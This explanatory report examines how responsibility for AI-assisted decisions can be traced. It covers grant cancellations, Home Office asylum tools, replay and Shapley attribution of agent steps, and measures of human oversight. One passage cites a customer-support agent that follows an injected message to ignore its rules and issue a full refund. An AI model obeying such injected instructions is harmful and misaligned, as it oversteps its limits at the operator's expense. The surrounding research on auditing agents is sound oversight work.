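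ChatGPT's answers may also have had less effect on the outcome than the examples suggest. According to the plaintiffs' memorandum, after selecting more than 1,000 grants for supposed links to DEI, the pair moved on to the remaining Biden-era grants whose ideas they thought didn't fit the administration's priorities. McDonald testified that the objective was "a clean slate". If nearly every grant was going to be cancelled anyway, a "no" from ChatGPT would rarely have prevented a cancellation. Its answers probably influenced the reasons recorded for the cancellations more than the number of grants cancelled.

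That makes the case superficially similar to the supplier example, where no single step changed the outcome. Reversing one of ChatGPT's answers probably wouldn't have saved the grant either, because two people intended to cancel it. An investigator who tested only whether each step made a difference would get the same result in both cases and could miss that someone decided the outcome in only one of them.

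### Two tools for two halves of an asylum claim

Nothing comparable has come to light at the Home Office, where an official decides each asylum claim and nobody is known to have wanted a particular result. The official has to determine whether the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, based on what the applicant said in interviews and information about the country they left.

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's country information. The department rolled out the search tool in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026.

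It had tried them out in 2024, and the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the design and results:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
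| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Technical specialists checked all the interview summaries before officials saw any of them. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Officials in the pilot therefore worked only with vetted summaries. In ordinary use, at the same error rate, about one summary in eleven would reach an official with a fault unless specialists kept checking every one.

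Even though the summaries had been vetted, 23 per cent of users weren't fully confident in the information. If that figure comes from the survey after the first phase, which had 26 responses, it represents six people. Only 42 per cent of respondents felt the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some users also complained that it didn't show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left this out to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a statement had to search for its source.

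### Whether the tools changed any decisions

The evaluation addressed this in three ways. First, reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions. They upheld a similar share of decisions made with and without each tool, and none of the faults they found in the summarisation pilot seemed to involve the tool. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and a quality check can't show whether an official would have decided differently without the tool. Two competent officials can reach opposite conclusions on a borderline claim and both pass the check, just as the AI analysts' conflicting results passed their audit.

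The Home Office also compared outcomes directly. In the summarisation pilot, it found no significant difference between the two groups for the most common nationality, but accepted that the numbers were too small to test for differences across all characteristics. In the search pilot, outcomes were similar across nationalities and types of claim.

These comparisons could have detected only a large effect. Suppose about half of all claims succeed and the cases are independent of each other. With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 11 percentage points, so the pilot would probably have missed a smaller true difference. The comparison for the most common nationality used only some of those cases, so its margin was wider. A tool that turned 5 successful claims in every 100 into refusals could easily have gone unnoticed.

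Finally, the evaluators interviewed 11 officials about the summaries, and none felt that the tool had influenced their decisions. That is weak evidence, given that the statistics practitioners in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial rarely mentioned an agent whose suggestions they had mostly followed. The evaluation nevertheless concludes that the summarisation tool "did not impact on decision quality", although its summary of the findings says only that the tools didn't appear to.

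Officials with summaries spent 32 per cent less time reviewing transcripts, which implies roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. Some of them described the summary as a refresher, and an official who knows the case may simply find the relevant passage sooner, which is harmless. But officials may also have skipped parts of the transcript that the summary made seem unimportant, which could change a decision, and the recorded times don't show whether this happened.

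### A tool that cannot decide a claim

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2025) said the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". In April 2026, he was asked how the department was monitoring their early use. In another answer titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) said that officials could not use the summarisation tool to decide a claim, because the Home Office had designed it as an aid with a "human in the loop".

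This claim describes the design fairly. The tool produces a summary, not a verdict, and users of the search tool are supposed to open the full country documents as well. These are real safeguards if officials have time to use them. But the claim is about who has the authority to decide, and a summary can influence a decision without that authority, just as the search in the supplier example can influence which supplier is chosen without being able to award the contract.

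*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from outside lawyers, makes a similar point. It argues that both tools write new text instead of indexing or organising the original material. They may therefore filter out facts that the official has a legal duty to consider. A fluent summary also gives an official less reason to go back to the applicant's own words in the transcript than an index would, even an index that misses a passage.

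The opinion also criticises the evidence on accuracy. The Home Office hasn't explained how it defined an inaccurate summary, or whether the faulty 9 per cent contained invented statements or ordinary omissions. It published no error rate for the search tool, only survey results on users' confidence, in which 5 per cent said they were not confident in the tool's accuracy. The opinion concludes that the department is failing to follow the government's own guidance on AI in significant respects, or that there are serious concerns that it is. That guidance calls for "meaningful human control at the right stage", which requires more than having a person somewhere in the process.

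Lawyers working for a campaigning organisation formed this view from public information, and no court has endorsed it. The opinion doesn't identify an applicant whose claim failed because of a bad summary. Such a person would have trouble coming forward because, as the lawyers understand it, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it will use AI on their claims or show them what the tools produce. EIN reported that the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions, but they would first need to find out that AI had played a part.

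The tools could plausibly have made decisions better. Officials working through a 50-page transcript without help also miss things, especially when they are tired, and a good summary might draw attention to a detail they would have overlooked. The pilot was too small to rule that out either.

### The two tools together

Officials can now use both tools on the same claim, but the Home Office piloted them at different times and in different units. None of the published findings covers their combined effect, and the legal opinion discusses both tools but includes no tests of them. When asked in March 2026 about the merits of using AI on asylum claims, Norris still cited the pilots' separate time savings. Another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, on benchmarking and error rates, also relies on the original case counts.

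The combination could matter because an official's question to the search tool depends on what they think the claim is about. Suppose an applicant mentions once, on page 31, that her brother organised a strike, and the summary leaves it out. The official asks the search tool about women from her region and gets an accurate answer that doesn't mention the families of union organisers. Anyone who checked that answer against the country documents would find nothing wrong. Together, the summary and the answer make a consistent case file that omits the most important fact.

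Separate pilots would tend not to reveal this. In the summarisation pilot, an official who searched the country documents by hand might have come across a section on trade unions and remembered the brother. In the search pilot, officials weren't relying on the summarisation tool's account of the interview. Doing either task by hand could have made up for an omission in the other, and using both tools removes some of that protection. How often this happens is unknown. The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for findings to be published and independently reviewed, and for caseworkers to receive comprehensive guidance with any future version.

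### A named decider and an unmeasured influence

The grants case and the asylum tools leave an investigator with different problems. The court could name the people who decided to cancel the grants, although nobody knows how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. In an asylum case, the department can presumably name the official who decided, but that doesn't show how much the tools shaped the official's view of the claim. If a summary left out the strike, the official may believe they considered everything.

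Neither set of records can show how common such cases are. The grants case is unusually well documented because the plaintiffs questioned officials under oath. Other agencies where nobody has sued may have similar spreadsheets, or this case may have been exceptional. The asylum tools became known through a published evaluation and questions in Parliament, and many organisations that use similar software would never face either.

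The records also can't show whether an official working from the transcript alone would have decided a claim differently, because each asylum claim normally gets one decision at a time and no second official decides the same claim that way. The Home Office could have second officials do this for a sample of past claims, or it could randomly assign new claims to four groups: no tools, summaries only, search only, and both. It would need roughly 1,600 claims in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups, assuming about half of claims succeed.

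## Finding the step at which an outcome was settled

An investigator can sometimes restart an AI agent partway through a task, let it choose again at one step, and record what changes. Researchers call this resampling. Repeating it many times gives a probability, such as the chance that supplier A would still have won. These probabilities can show when an outcome became hard to change, which is difficult to tell from a log.

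### Why the log is not enough

An outcome is often settled before the step that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The log shows the money leaving at the refund call, but the agent had decided on the refund one step earlier. In the supplier example, A's name appears last, after the four choices that led to it.

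Errors also recur in logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. A search of the log for "Quincy" would find it more than once, but only the first appearance is the misreading.

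Reading a log isn't enough to tell what caused an outcome from what merely accompanied it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label based on reading a finished transcript can separate the two. Suppose a company's worst purchases tend to have long memos. Long memos may mislead the people who sign them, or difficult purchases may take longer to explain, and the logs would look the same either way. To find out which is true, someone has to shorten the memo and rerun the rest of the task.

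### How often a model names the right step

Researchers have nevertheless put a lot of work into getting language models to find the responsible step by reading logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, which was built from 184 logs of failed tasks. Three experts labelled the decisive step in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best automated method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

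The best score on the full set is now about 47 per cent. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached it by selecting the steps that contributed to the final answer and showing the model mainly those. The model also saw the correct answer to each task, but Guo and colleagues matched the score without giving their model the answers. The score is roughly three times the 2025 figure, though the comparison isn't exact because the earlier figure is an average over several settings.

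Scores vary greatly with the kind of log:

| Logs | Average length | Best score for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter logs | 9 steps | 55% |
| Who&When, longer logs | 52 steps | 36% |
| LongRCA | 156 steps | 24% |
| Who&When Pro (planted errors) | 6 steps | 91% |

The first three scores come from tests by Luo and colleagues, who found that a rival method running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the longer Who&When logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 on the longer logs, but the test used only 28 of them, so each log changes the score by almost four points.

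The 91 per cent comes from *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on a benchmark where researchers had inserted one error into each run. The method had trained on other examples from the same benchmark. It scored 45 and 33 per cent on the two parts of Who&When, where the failures arose naturally. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 91 per cent on planted errors and 27 per cent on a set of natural failures. Its method compares words and fragments of words without using a language model to follow the reasoning, so planted errors may stand out by their wording. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, Guo and colleagues could identify the planted step from a field left in the log, and they removed that field before testing.

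Models may also hold more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen 7B, which named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the shorter logs. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found that step in 48 per cent. But the classifier learned from the experts' labels, so its accuracy can't show whether those labels identify the true cause.

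That limit applies to all of these scores. Liao, Zhai and colleagues point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that the labels rest on expert judgement. The experts imagined correcting a step, but nobody made the correction and reran the task. The experts also had to choose which of several questions to answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Neither question fits the supplier example well, because it contains no mistake to correct.

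### Running the rest of the task again

Shah uses an actual rerun instead of an imagined correction. The method treats a run as a causal model, meaning a description of what determines what. At each step, the agent sees its instructions, its tools and everything that has happened so far. It samples one of the actions it might take, and the tool returns a result. At the end, a scoring rule scores the outcome from 0 to 1, such as 1 for an improper refund and 0 for a proper one.

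An investigator can then intervene at one step by resampling the agent's action (having the agent choose again), forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history or switching to another model. Resampling is the basic test because the agent faces the same choice under the same conditions. The investigator then lets the run continue from the new action to a new outcome. Repeating this many times gives the share of reruns that end badly, with a margin of error.

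Rerunning everything after a step can, however, make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose the purchasing agent begins by choosing a file name. If the investigator reruns the task from there, supplier A wins 31 per cent of the time, the same as in reruns that start at retrieval. The file name would seem to matter as much as retrieval, although it doesn't affect which supplier the agent chooses.

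For this reason, Shah looks for the point of commitment rather than the step with the largest effect. The point of commitment is the last step at which deciding again could still change the outcome. In practice, this is the latest step whose measured effect is too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues' experts looked for the earliest step that could have kept the run from failing, so the two approaches can pick steps at opposite ends of the same log.

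Some outcomes depend on several steps together. If a failure occurs only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents it, so each seems fully responsible and their effects add up to twice the harm. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. TheMethod fixes the steps at their actual choices one at a time, while the agent still chooses the others at random. A step's Shapley value is the average rise in the outcome's probability when that step is fixed, taken over every possible order.

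With four steps there are 16 sets of steps to hold fixed, and with 20 there are more than a million. Shah's program therefore tries a random sample of orders and reports the uncertainty in the result.

Shah tested the program on two artificial chains with known answers. In the first, a three-step chain, the middle step decided the outcome, and the program identified it. In the second, a bad outcome required two steps to go wrong together, and a third step was irrelevant. The program gave these three steps Shapley values of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The values sum to 0.909, and the correct total is 0.91.

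The correct total implies that each of the two steps went wrong 30 per cent of the time, so both went wrong 9 per cent of the time. Rerunning from the first step would therefore cut the probability of failure by 0.91, and rerunning from the second would cut it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the total to be shared, so only the Shapley values can serve as shares.

These tests show that the program does its arithmetic correctly on short chains. They provide little evidence about a real agent with dozens of steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that Shah gives no figure for how closely replayed runs match the originals.

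### Three answers for the supplier example

In the supplier example, A wins if the agent takes the first option in at least three of the four steps, and the agent took it in all four. Rerunning the task from retrieval gives A its original 5 in 16 chance of winning. Rerunning from ranking keeps the original search, so A needs two of the remaining three steps and wins half the time. If the rerun starts from drafting, A needs only one of the last two and wins three times in four. By the framing step, A already has the three it needs, so it wins whichever option the agent chooses there.

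| Step | A's chance if the agent decides again from here on | A's chance if only this step changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 5/16 | 1 | 11/64 |
| Ranking | 1/2 | 1 | 11/64 |
| Drafting | 3/4 | 1 | 11/64 |
| Framing | 1 | 1 | 11/64 |

Drafting is the point of commitment because it is the last step where deciding again could lead to B. But reversing any single step, including drafting, still does not change the outcome.

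The Shapley values depend on how much A's chance rises as each step is fixed. The chance is 5/16 with no steps fixed, 8/16 with one, 12/16 with two, and 1 with three or four, so the successive rises are 3/16, 4/16, 4/16 and 0. Each step is equally likely to come at any of the four places in the order, so its Shapley value is the average rise, 11/64, or about 17 per cent. The four values sum to 11/16, the difference between A's 5/16 chance before the run and its certainty afterwards.

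These answers differ because they measure different things. The point of commitment shows when a director had to step in to have a real chance of getting B, which was by the time the agent drafted the memo. The zeros show that redoing any one step and keeping the rest would not have changed the outcome. Shapley values divide credit among the steps regardless of when each happened, so framing gets as much as retrieval even though it came too late to affect this run.

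Drafting the memo was the point of commitment only because it was the third step. If the agent had drafted an argument before ranking the suppliers, ranking would have been the point of commitment, so it would be a mistake to blame drafting itself.

The manager who corrected one step at a time was wrong to conclude from the zeros that the steps were harmless. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of ways to trace what each part of a run contributed, describes a method that removes random groups of passages from the material a model reads. This can reveal overlaps that removing one passage at a time misses. An investigator could likewise change agent steps in pairs, which here would select B.

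The results change if each step influences the next. Suppose retrieval is still a coin flip, but each later step matches the one before it nine times in ten. A's chance is then 45 per cent if the agent starts again from retrieval, 83 per cent from ranking, 91 per cent from drafting and 100 per cent from framing. Drafting is still the point of commitment, but the largest jump now comes from holding the retrieval result fixed. If a 91 per cent chance counts as settled, the outcome was settled once the agent had ranked the suppliers.

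The point of commitment also becomes harder to detect. In this version, if an investigator reran the task 20 times from drafting, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that every run ended in A, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that drafting came too late to matter. Reporting A's chance at every step is therefore more informative than naming a single step as the point of commitment. Combining those chances into one measure of the agent's authority is a separate problem.

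### When an idle step looks decisive

Mahale (2026) shows in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* how far such measurements can mislead even when the true causes are known. The test chain has four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1. The retrieval step produces its value at random. The final tool call copies that value nine times in ten and otherwise produces the other value. The outcome is the average of these two steps' values. The remaining two steps produce random values that nothing depends on.

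Take a run in which retrieval and the tool call both produced a 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale calculates how much the outcome changes on average when one step chooses again:

| Step | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse their original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Idle step before retrieval | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Idle step after retrieval | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

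When later steps make new choices, the idle first step seems exactly as important as the retrieval step. This is the file-name problem again, and Mahale proves that it occurs in every run of this chain. No effect-size cut-off could separate the two steps.

The right-hand column shows a possible remedy, called common random numbers. A computer makes a random choice by drawing a number and looking up which action it corresponds to. If later steps reuse their original numbers, their actions change only when something they depend on has changed, so idle steps have an effect of exactly zero.

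However, a step can influence the outcome and still have a measured effect of zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of retrieval, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is one half whichever value retrieval has. Retrieval's direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel exactly in these runs, so more reruns wouldn't reveal them.

This exact cancellation occurs only when retrieval and the tool call count equally. It never appeared at the other weightings Mahale tried, so the one-in-ten figure describes this chain and shouldn't be used as an estimate for real agents. Misleading zeros also have other causes. With common random numbers, changing any one step in the original supplier example has zero effect, because the other three are enough to select A.

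Resampling also misses the influence of a step that always makes the same choice. Suppose someone has set the purchasing agent to sort by total cost every time, while the other three steps still vary. A now wins 50 per cent of the time instead of 31. But the agent sorts by cost again whenever the investigator resamples the ranking step, so that step gets a Shapley value of zero. An investigator could detect its influence by forcing the agent to sort by delivery record, which would lower A's chance to one in eight. Mahale recommends checking how often a step's action changed under resampling before interpreting a zero, because resampling can't measure the influence of a step whose action never changed.

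Two reasonable rules can also select different steps in the same run. Mahale ran the four-step chain 60 times and applied Shah's point-of-commitment rule, which selected the tool call every time. A rule that picks the step with the largest effect under common random numbers selected retrieval in 52 of those runs. Mahale doesn't treat either rule as wrong. The outcome became inevitable at the tool call, but retrieval was the step whose own choice most affected it. Auditors who name a step should therefore also explain in what sense that step settled the outcome.

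Another way to measure a step's influence is to change it and force all the later steps to repeat their original actions. This isolates the step's direct effect, but it can create runs that the agent would rarely produce. In Mahale's chain, changing retrieval while keeping the tool call's action produces a combination that occurs only one time in ten. Similarly, a purchasing agent that ranked suppliers by delivery record might almost never go on to write a memo arguing from price. The finding that reversing one step alone changes nothing would then be correct, but it would describe a situation that hardly ever arises.

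Mahale also planned to test whether the information monitoring tools commonly show, such as how long a step took or how much text it produced, points to the steps that caused a decision. The experiment required a live system making regulated decisions, and none was available, so Mahale published the plan without running it. Nobody yet knows how often these misleading results occur in working systems.

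### What a faithful rerun needs

An investigator who restarts a task in the middle needs everything that could affect what happens next, and it is easy to leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored it from copies that a checksum showed were identical, and compared what followed with the original run.

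The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved copies had left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when tools would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference. Five restored copies had always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. The final score never changed in these tests, so the error might not have misled someone who cared only about the outcome. But the script was simple, and an agent that reacts to a failed tool by trying something else could reach a different outcome.

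Language models add variation that is harder to remove. Mahale cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a model, at the setting meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different replies. The replies differed because the load on the server varied, which slightly changed how it carried out the calculations. This is a serious obstacle to using common random numbers, which requires later steps to repeat their earlier draws exactly, but it matters less for Shah's method, which measures probabilities and allows for variation between reruns.

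Finding the step that settled an outcome requires much more than an ordinary log. Mahale's proposed standard, which is separate from what the law requires organisations to keep, includes the order of the steps, the earlier output each step used, and the random draws behind each step's choice.

Tools with real effects create another difficulty. Rerunning the refund agent 100 times with its real tools could issue 100 refunds, so Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones out of scope. But a simulated tool has to answer requests that the original run never made. The purchasing agent searched past purchases, and a rerun might search current market offers instead. To answer that search fairly, the investigator needs the offers from the original day, which the company may not have saved. Retrieval, where options first disappear, may therefore be the hardest step to rerun faithfully. Liu and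 Li list hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services among the limits of replay, and note that the text of a run isn't enough to reconstruct them.

Human reviewers are even harder to include in a rerun, because nobody can restore them to the state they were in before they decided. Their recorded approvals also cover only what they saw. If a rerun ranks the suppliers by delivery record, we can't tell from the log whether the person who approved the ranking by cost would have accepted the new one. Asking them now isn't reliable, because they may remember the case and know how it turned out.

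An investigator could instead show the rerun to new reviewers, but that would estimate how reviewers in general respond, not how this signatory would have responded. The investigator could also assume that everyone approves, because Claude Code users readily approve single actions, but in the supplier example that assumption can change the answer. If the signatory would have rejected the memo for A one time in ten and chosen B, the outcome was still open when the agent finished. The signature then settled it, and a replay that treats the signature as automatic would wrongly place the point of commitment at drafting.

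## Measuring cumulative authority

An agent's cumulative authority is the extent to which its combined steps, rather than a human choice, determined an outcome. There is no accepted way to measure it. Mahale cites a survey that classes the existing measures of agents' execution histories as proposed, with no agreed definitions or standard tests. The candidate measures need different data and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchase.

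### A commitment profile

A commitment profile gives the probability of the eventual outcome before the agent starts and again after each step. An investigator could estimate it by rerunning the task many times from each point. The profile extends Shah's replay method for illustration, and nobody has validated it as a measure.

In the supplier example, the profile for supplier A is 5/16, 1/2, 3/4, 1, 1. The signatory therefore acts after the outcome is settled. Small changes to the example produce quite different profiles:

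| Run that ends with A | Start | After retrieval | After ranking | After drafting | After framing | After signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option at all four steps; signatory accepts every memo | 31% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same steps; signatory refuses one in ten memos for A and buys from B | 28% | 45% | 68% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Second option at retrieval, first option afterwards; signatory accepts every memo | 31% | 13% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

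In the second run, A's chance rose by 72 points, and the signature accounts for 10 of them, or about 14 per cent. The third run ends in the same contract as the first, but B still had an even chance until the agent framed the memo.

The profile shows when the probability rose but not who caused the rise. It would be 100 per cent throughout if a director had compared the suppliers and told the agent to recommend A, or if a forgotten default always made the agent recommend A. Only the director's instruction is a human choice, so an investigator also has to find out how the agent was set up to recommend A.

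Estimating a probability near one half to within five percentage points takes about 400 reruns from each point in the chain. Shah also warns that using a model to judge outcomes adds noise, though this wouldn't matter for a purchase, because the investigator can read the supplier's name.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar curve inside single decisions. A language model moved around a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal, reasoning in writing before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model choose a direction, and recorded the probability of each option. The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 35 per cent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92 per cent in the final quarter.

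The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated a choice explicitly, the preference had almost always stabilised earlier, so a reader would usually date the decision too late. But the model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling, so a forced answer shows what it prefers at that moment but not how likely it is to keep that preference. An investigator who wants a commitment profile has to let the agent continue to the end.

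Comparing a run with earlier attempts at the same task could take less computation than rerunning it. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) had agents attempt each task 50 times, then trained classifiers to distinguish successes from failures using the agents' actions and the responses they received. In the best case, the classifier scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 95 per cent of the time. One version makes predictions during an attempt and abstains when its confidence is low.

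These predictions concern success and failure, not a choice between two acceptable suppliers. Like labels based on reading a log, they can't identify causes. Gill and colleagues discarded tasks on which all ten trial attempts ended the same way, which makes sense for their purpose. But the same rule would discard a task on which a purchasing agent always chose supplier A, even though the agent's influence might be especially large there.

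### Options that never reach a person

The option-removal rate is the share of options that an agent removes before a person sees them. If a search returns 40 suppliers and the memo names two, the rate is 95 per cent. A company could calculate this from an ordinary log without rerunning anything.

The result depends on what counts as an option. If the search missed another 20 suitable suppliers, the true rate is about 97 per cent, but those suppliers don't appear in the log. On the other hand, many of the 38 discarded suppliers might not make boxes at all, and the company would want those discarded.

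A rate of zero doesn't show that the person chose freely, either. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the recommendations strongly influenced who got an interview even though every candidate stayed on the screen. The packaging memo could describe both A and B and still steer the signatory towards A.

A more informative test would be to give some buyers the full list and record how often they choose a supplier the agent had removed. The removals would matter much less if this happened in 3 purchases out of 100 than in 30. This test takes more work, and someone other than the agent has to compile the list, or it will have the same gaps as the search.

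### How often people overturn a recommendation

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) suggests that a hospital could track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If overrides become rare, the system may have gained authority in practice even though it is still formally advisory.

A low overturn rate could also mean that the advice is good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are bad, and two reviewers each overturn 20. One is attentive and overturns 20 bad recommendations, leaving 10. The other picks 20 at random, and so probably overturns at most one bad recommendation along with 19 or 20 good ones. Both have an overturn rate of 2 per cent. The high approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason.

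The company can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors. If it mixes 50 recommendations it knows are bad into the queue, the attentive reviewer should catch about 33 and the random one about 1. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the company has to stop any that get through before they take effect. Anthropic's study of paid testers used this method.

In the supplier example, a blind second opinion works better than planting an error, because both suppliers are defensible. Another buyer chooses from the original bids without seeing the memo or the signatory's decision. Suppose signatories follow the memo 98 per cent of the time. If buyers who haven't seen the memo pick the recommended supplier 96 per cent of the time, the agent is mostly recommending what people would have chosen anyway. If they pick it only 60 per cent of the time, the memo is probably changing many decisions.

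The blind buyers must resemble the signatories in experience and priorities, or the gap could reflect a difference between the two groups. Overturning a recommendation also doesn't restore everything the agent removed, because a signatory who rejects A and picks B has still chosen from a list of two that the agent drew up.

### A person's share of the uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a formula for a person's own contribution to an outcome reached with automation. They published the final version in 2020. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

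*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The person's share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation took in, worked out and selected. The top line is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome for someone who knows what the automation did. Douer and Meyer attribute that remainder to the person. Where the automation gives a recommendation, *Y*, and the person takes the final action, *X*, the share equals [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*).

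Suppose an agent recommends A for half of all purchases and B for the other half, and the signatory follows 90 per cent of its recommendations, whichever supplier they name. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendation has 1 bit of uncertainty about which supplier will get the contract. Seeing it reduces that to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, so the signatory's share is 47 per cent, even though they changed only 10 per cent of the decisions. The share would be 14 per cent if they followed 98 per cent of recommendations, and zero if they followed all of them.

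When the signatory in the supplier example refuses one in ten memos that recommend A, the formula gives a human share of 17 per cent. This is close to the 14 per cent from the commitment profile, but the formula averages over all purchases, including those where the memo recommends B, while the profile describes one run.

The formula can mislead because it counts all variation in the person's behaviour as a contribution. A signatory who refuses one memo in ten at random gets the same share as one who refuses one in ten after reading the bids. If the agent recommended A every time, a signatory who refused one memo in ten would get a share of 100 per cent, because all the variation in the outcome would come from the refusals. If that signatory never refused, the formula would divide zero by zero.

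Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon system that identifies targets and leaves an operator to decide whether to attack. When the system was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent, even though the operator always made the final decision. This calculation assumes that operators know how good the system is and use its advice perfectly.

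The model also does not account for time and assumes behaviour is stable. That assumption fails when a reviewer's attention fades during a session. Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times when behaviour is changing.

### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model with 60 students in a simulated quality-control job. The students had to decide whether each rectangle was a defective item or a sound one; defective items tended to be longer. An automated classifier displayed its own result as a red or green square. For half of the students, the defective and sound items were hard to tell apart, and every student worked with both a weaker and a stronger classifier.

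| Student's own accuracy | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The model did well except where weak students used the stronger classifier. These students overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the classifier every time, so a larger human share is not always an improvement. This gap appeared again in a second experiment with 30 students, where the measured share was 43 per cent.

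The second experiment also included a classifier that was just as good at telling the items apart but raised far more false alarms, because it was set to treat a missed defect as much more serious. With this classifier, the students' measured share rose to 85 per cent, compared with the predicted 73. People can sensibly give less weight to a capable adviser whose priorities differ from theirs. A director who reads the packaging memo could do the same, but only if they know that the agent put price first.

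The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their average ratings closely matched the measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six experimental conditions. But their ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on what they had contributed.

These students were told to compare the two classifiers and learned after every trial whether they had been right. That may be why they judged their own contribution more accurately than the statistics practitioners in Herdağdelen and colleagues' study did. Signatories rarely get such quick feedback, so their sense of responsibility is probably a less reliable guide to their actual contribution.

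### Tracing actions back to people

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures based on an agent's records. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain of responsibility, from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started the work. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover.

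Suppose three actions each have a chain of four links: a user, an agent, an add-on and a tool. The record shows all four links for one action and three for each of the other two. Completeness is 33 per cent, and depth is (4 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 3.3. A perfect record of two-link chains would have a completeness of 100 per cent but a depth of only 2. A worse record can therefore have greater depth, and Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic.

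Calculating completeness requires knowing the true chains, which is easy in a test but may be impossible after an incident with poor logs. Nian and colleagues also let each organisation set its own pass mark and offer no evidence for where to set it. In their test of a tool that checks actions before they run, the records showed what carried out each action but not the full chain behind it.

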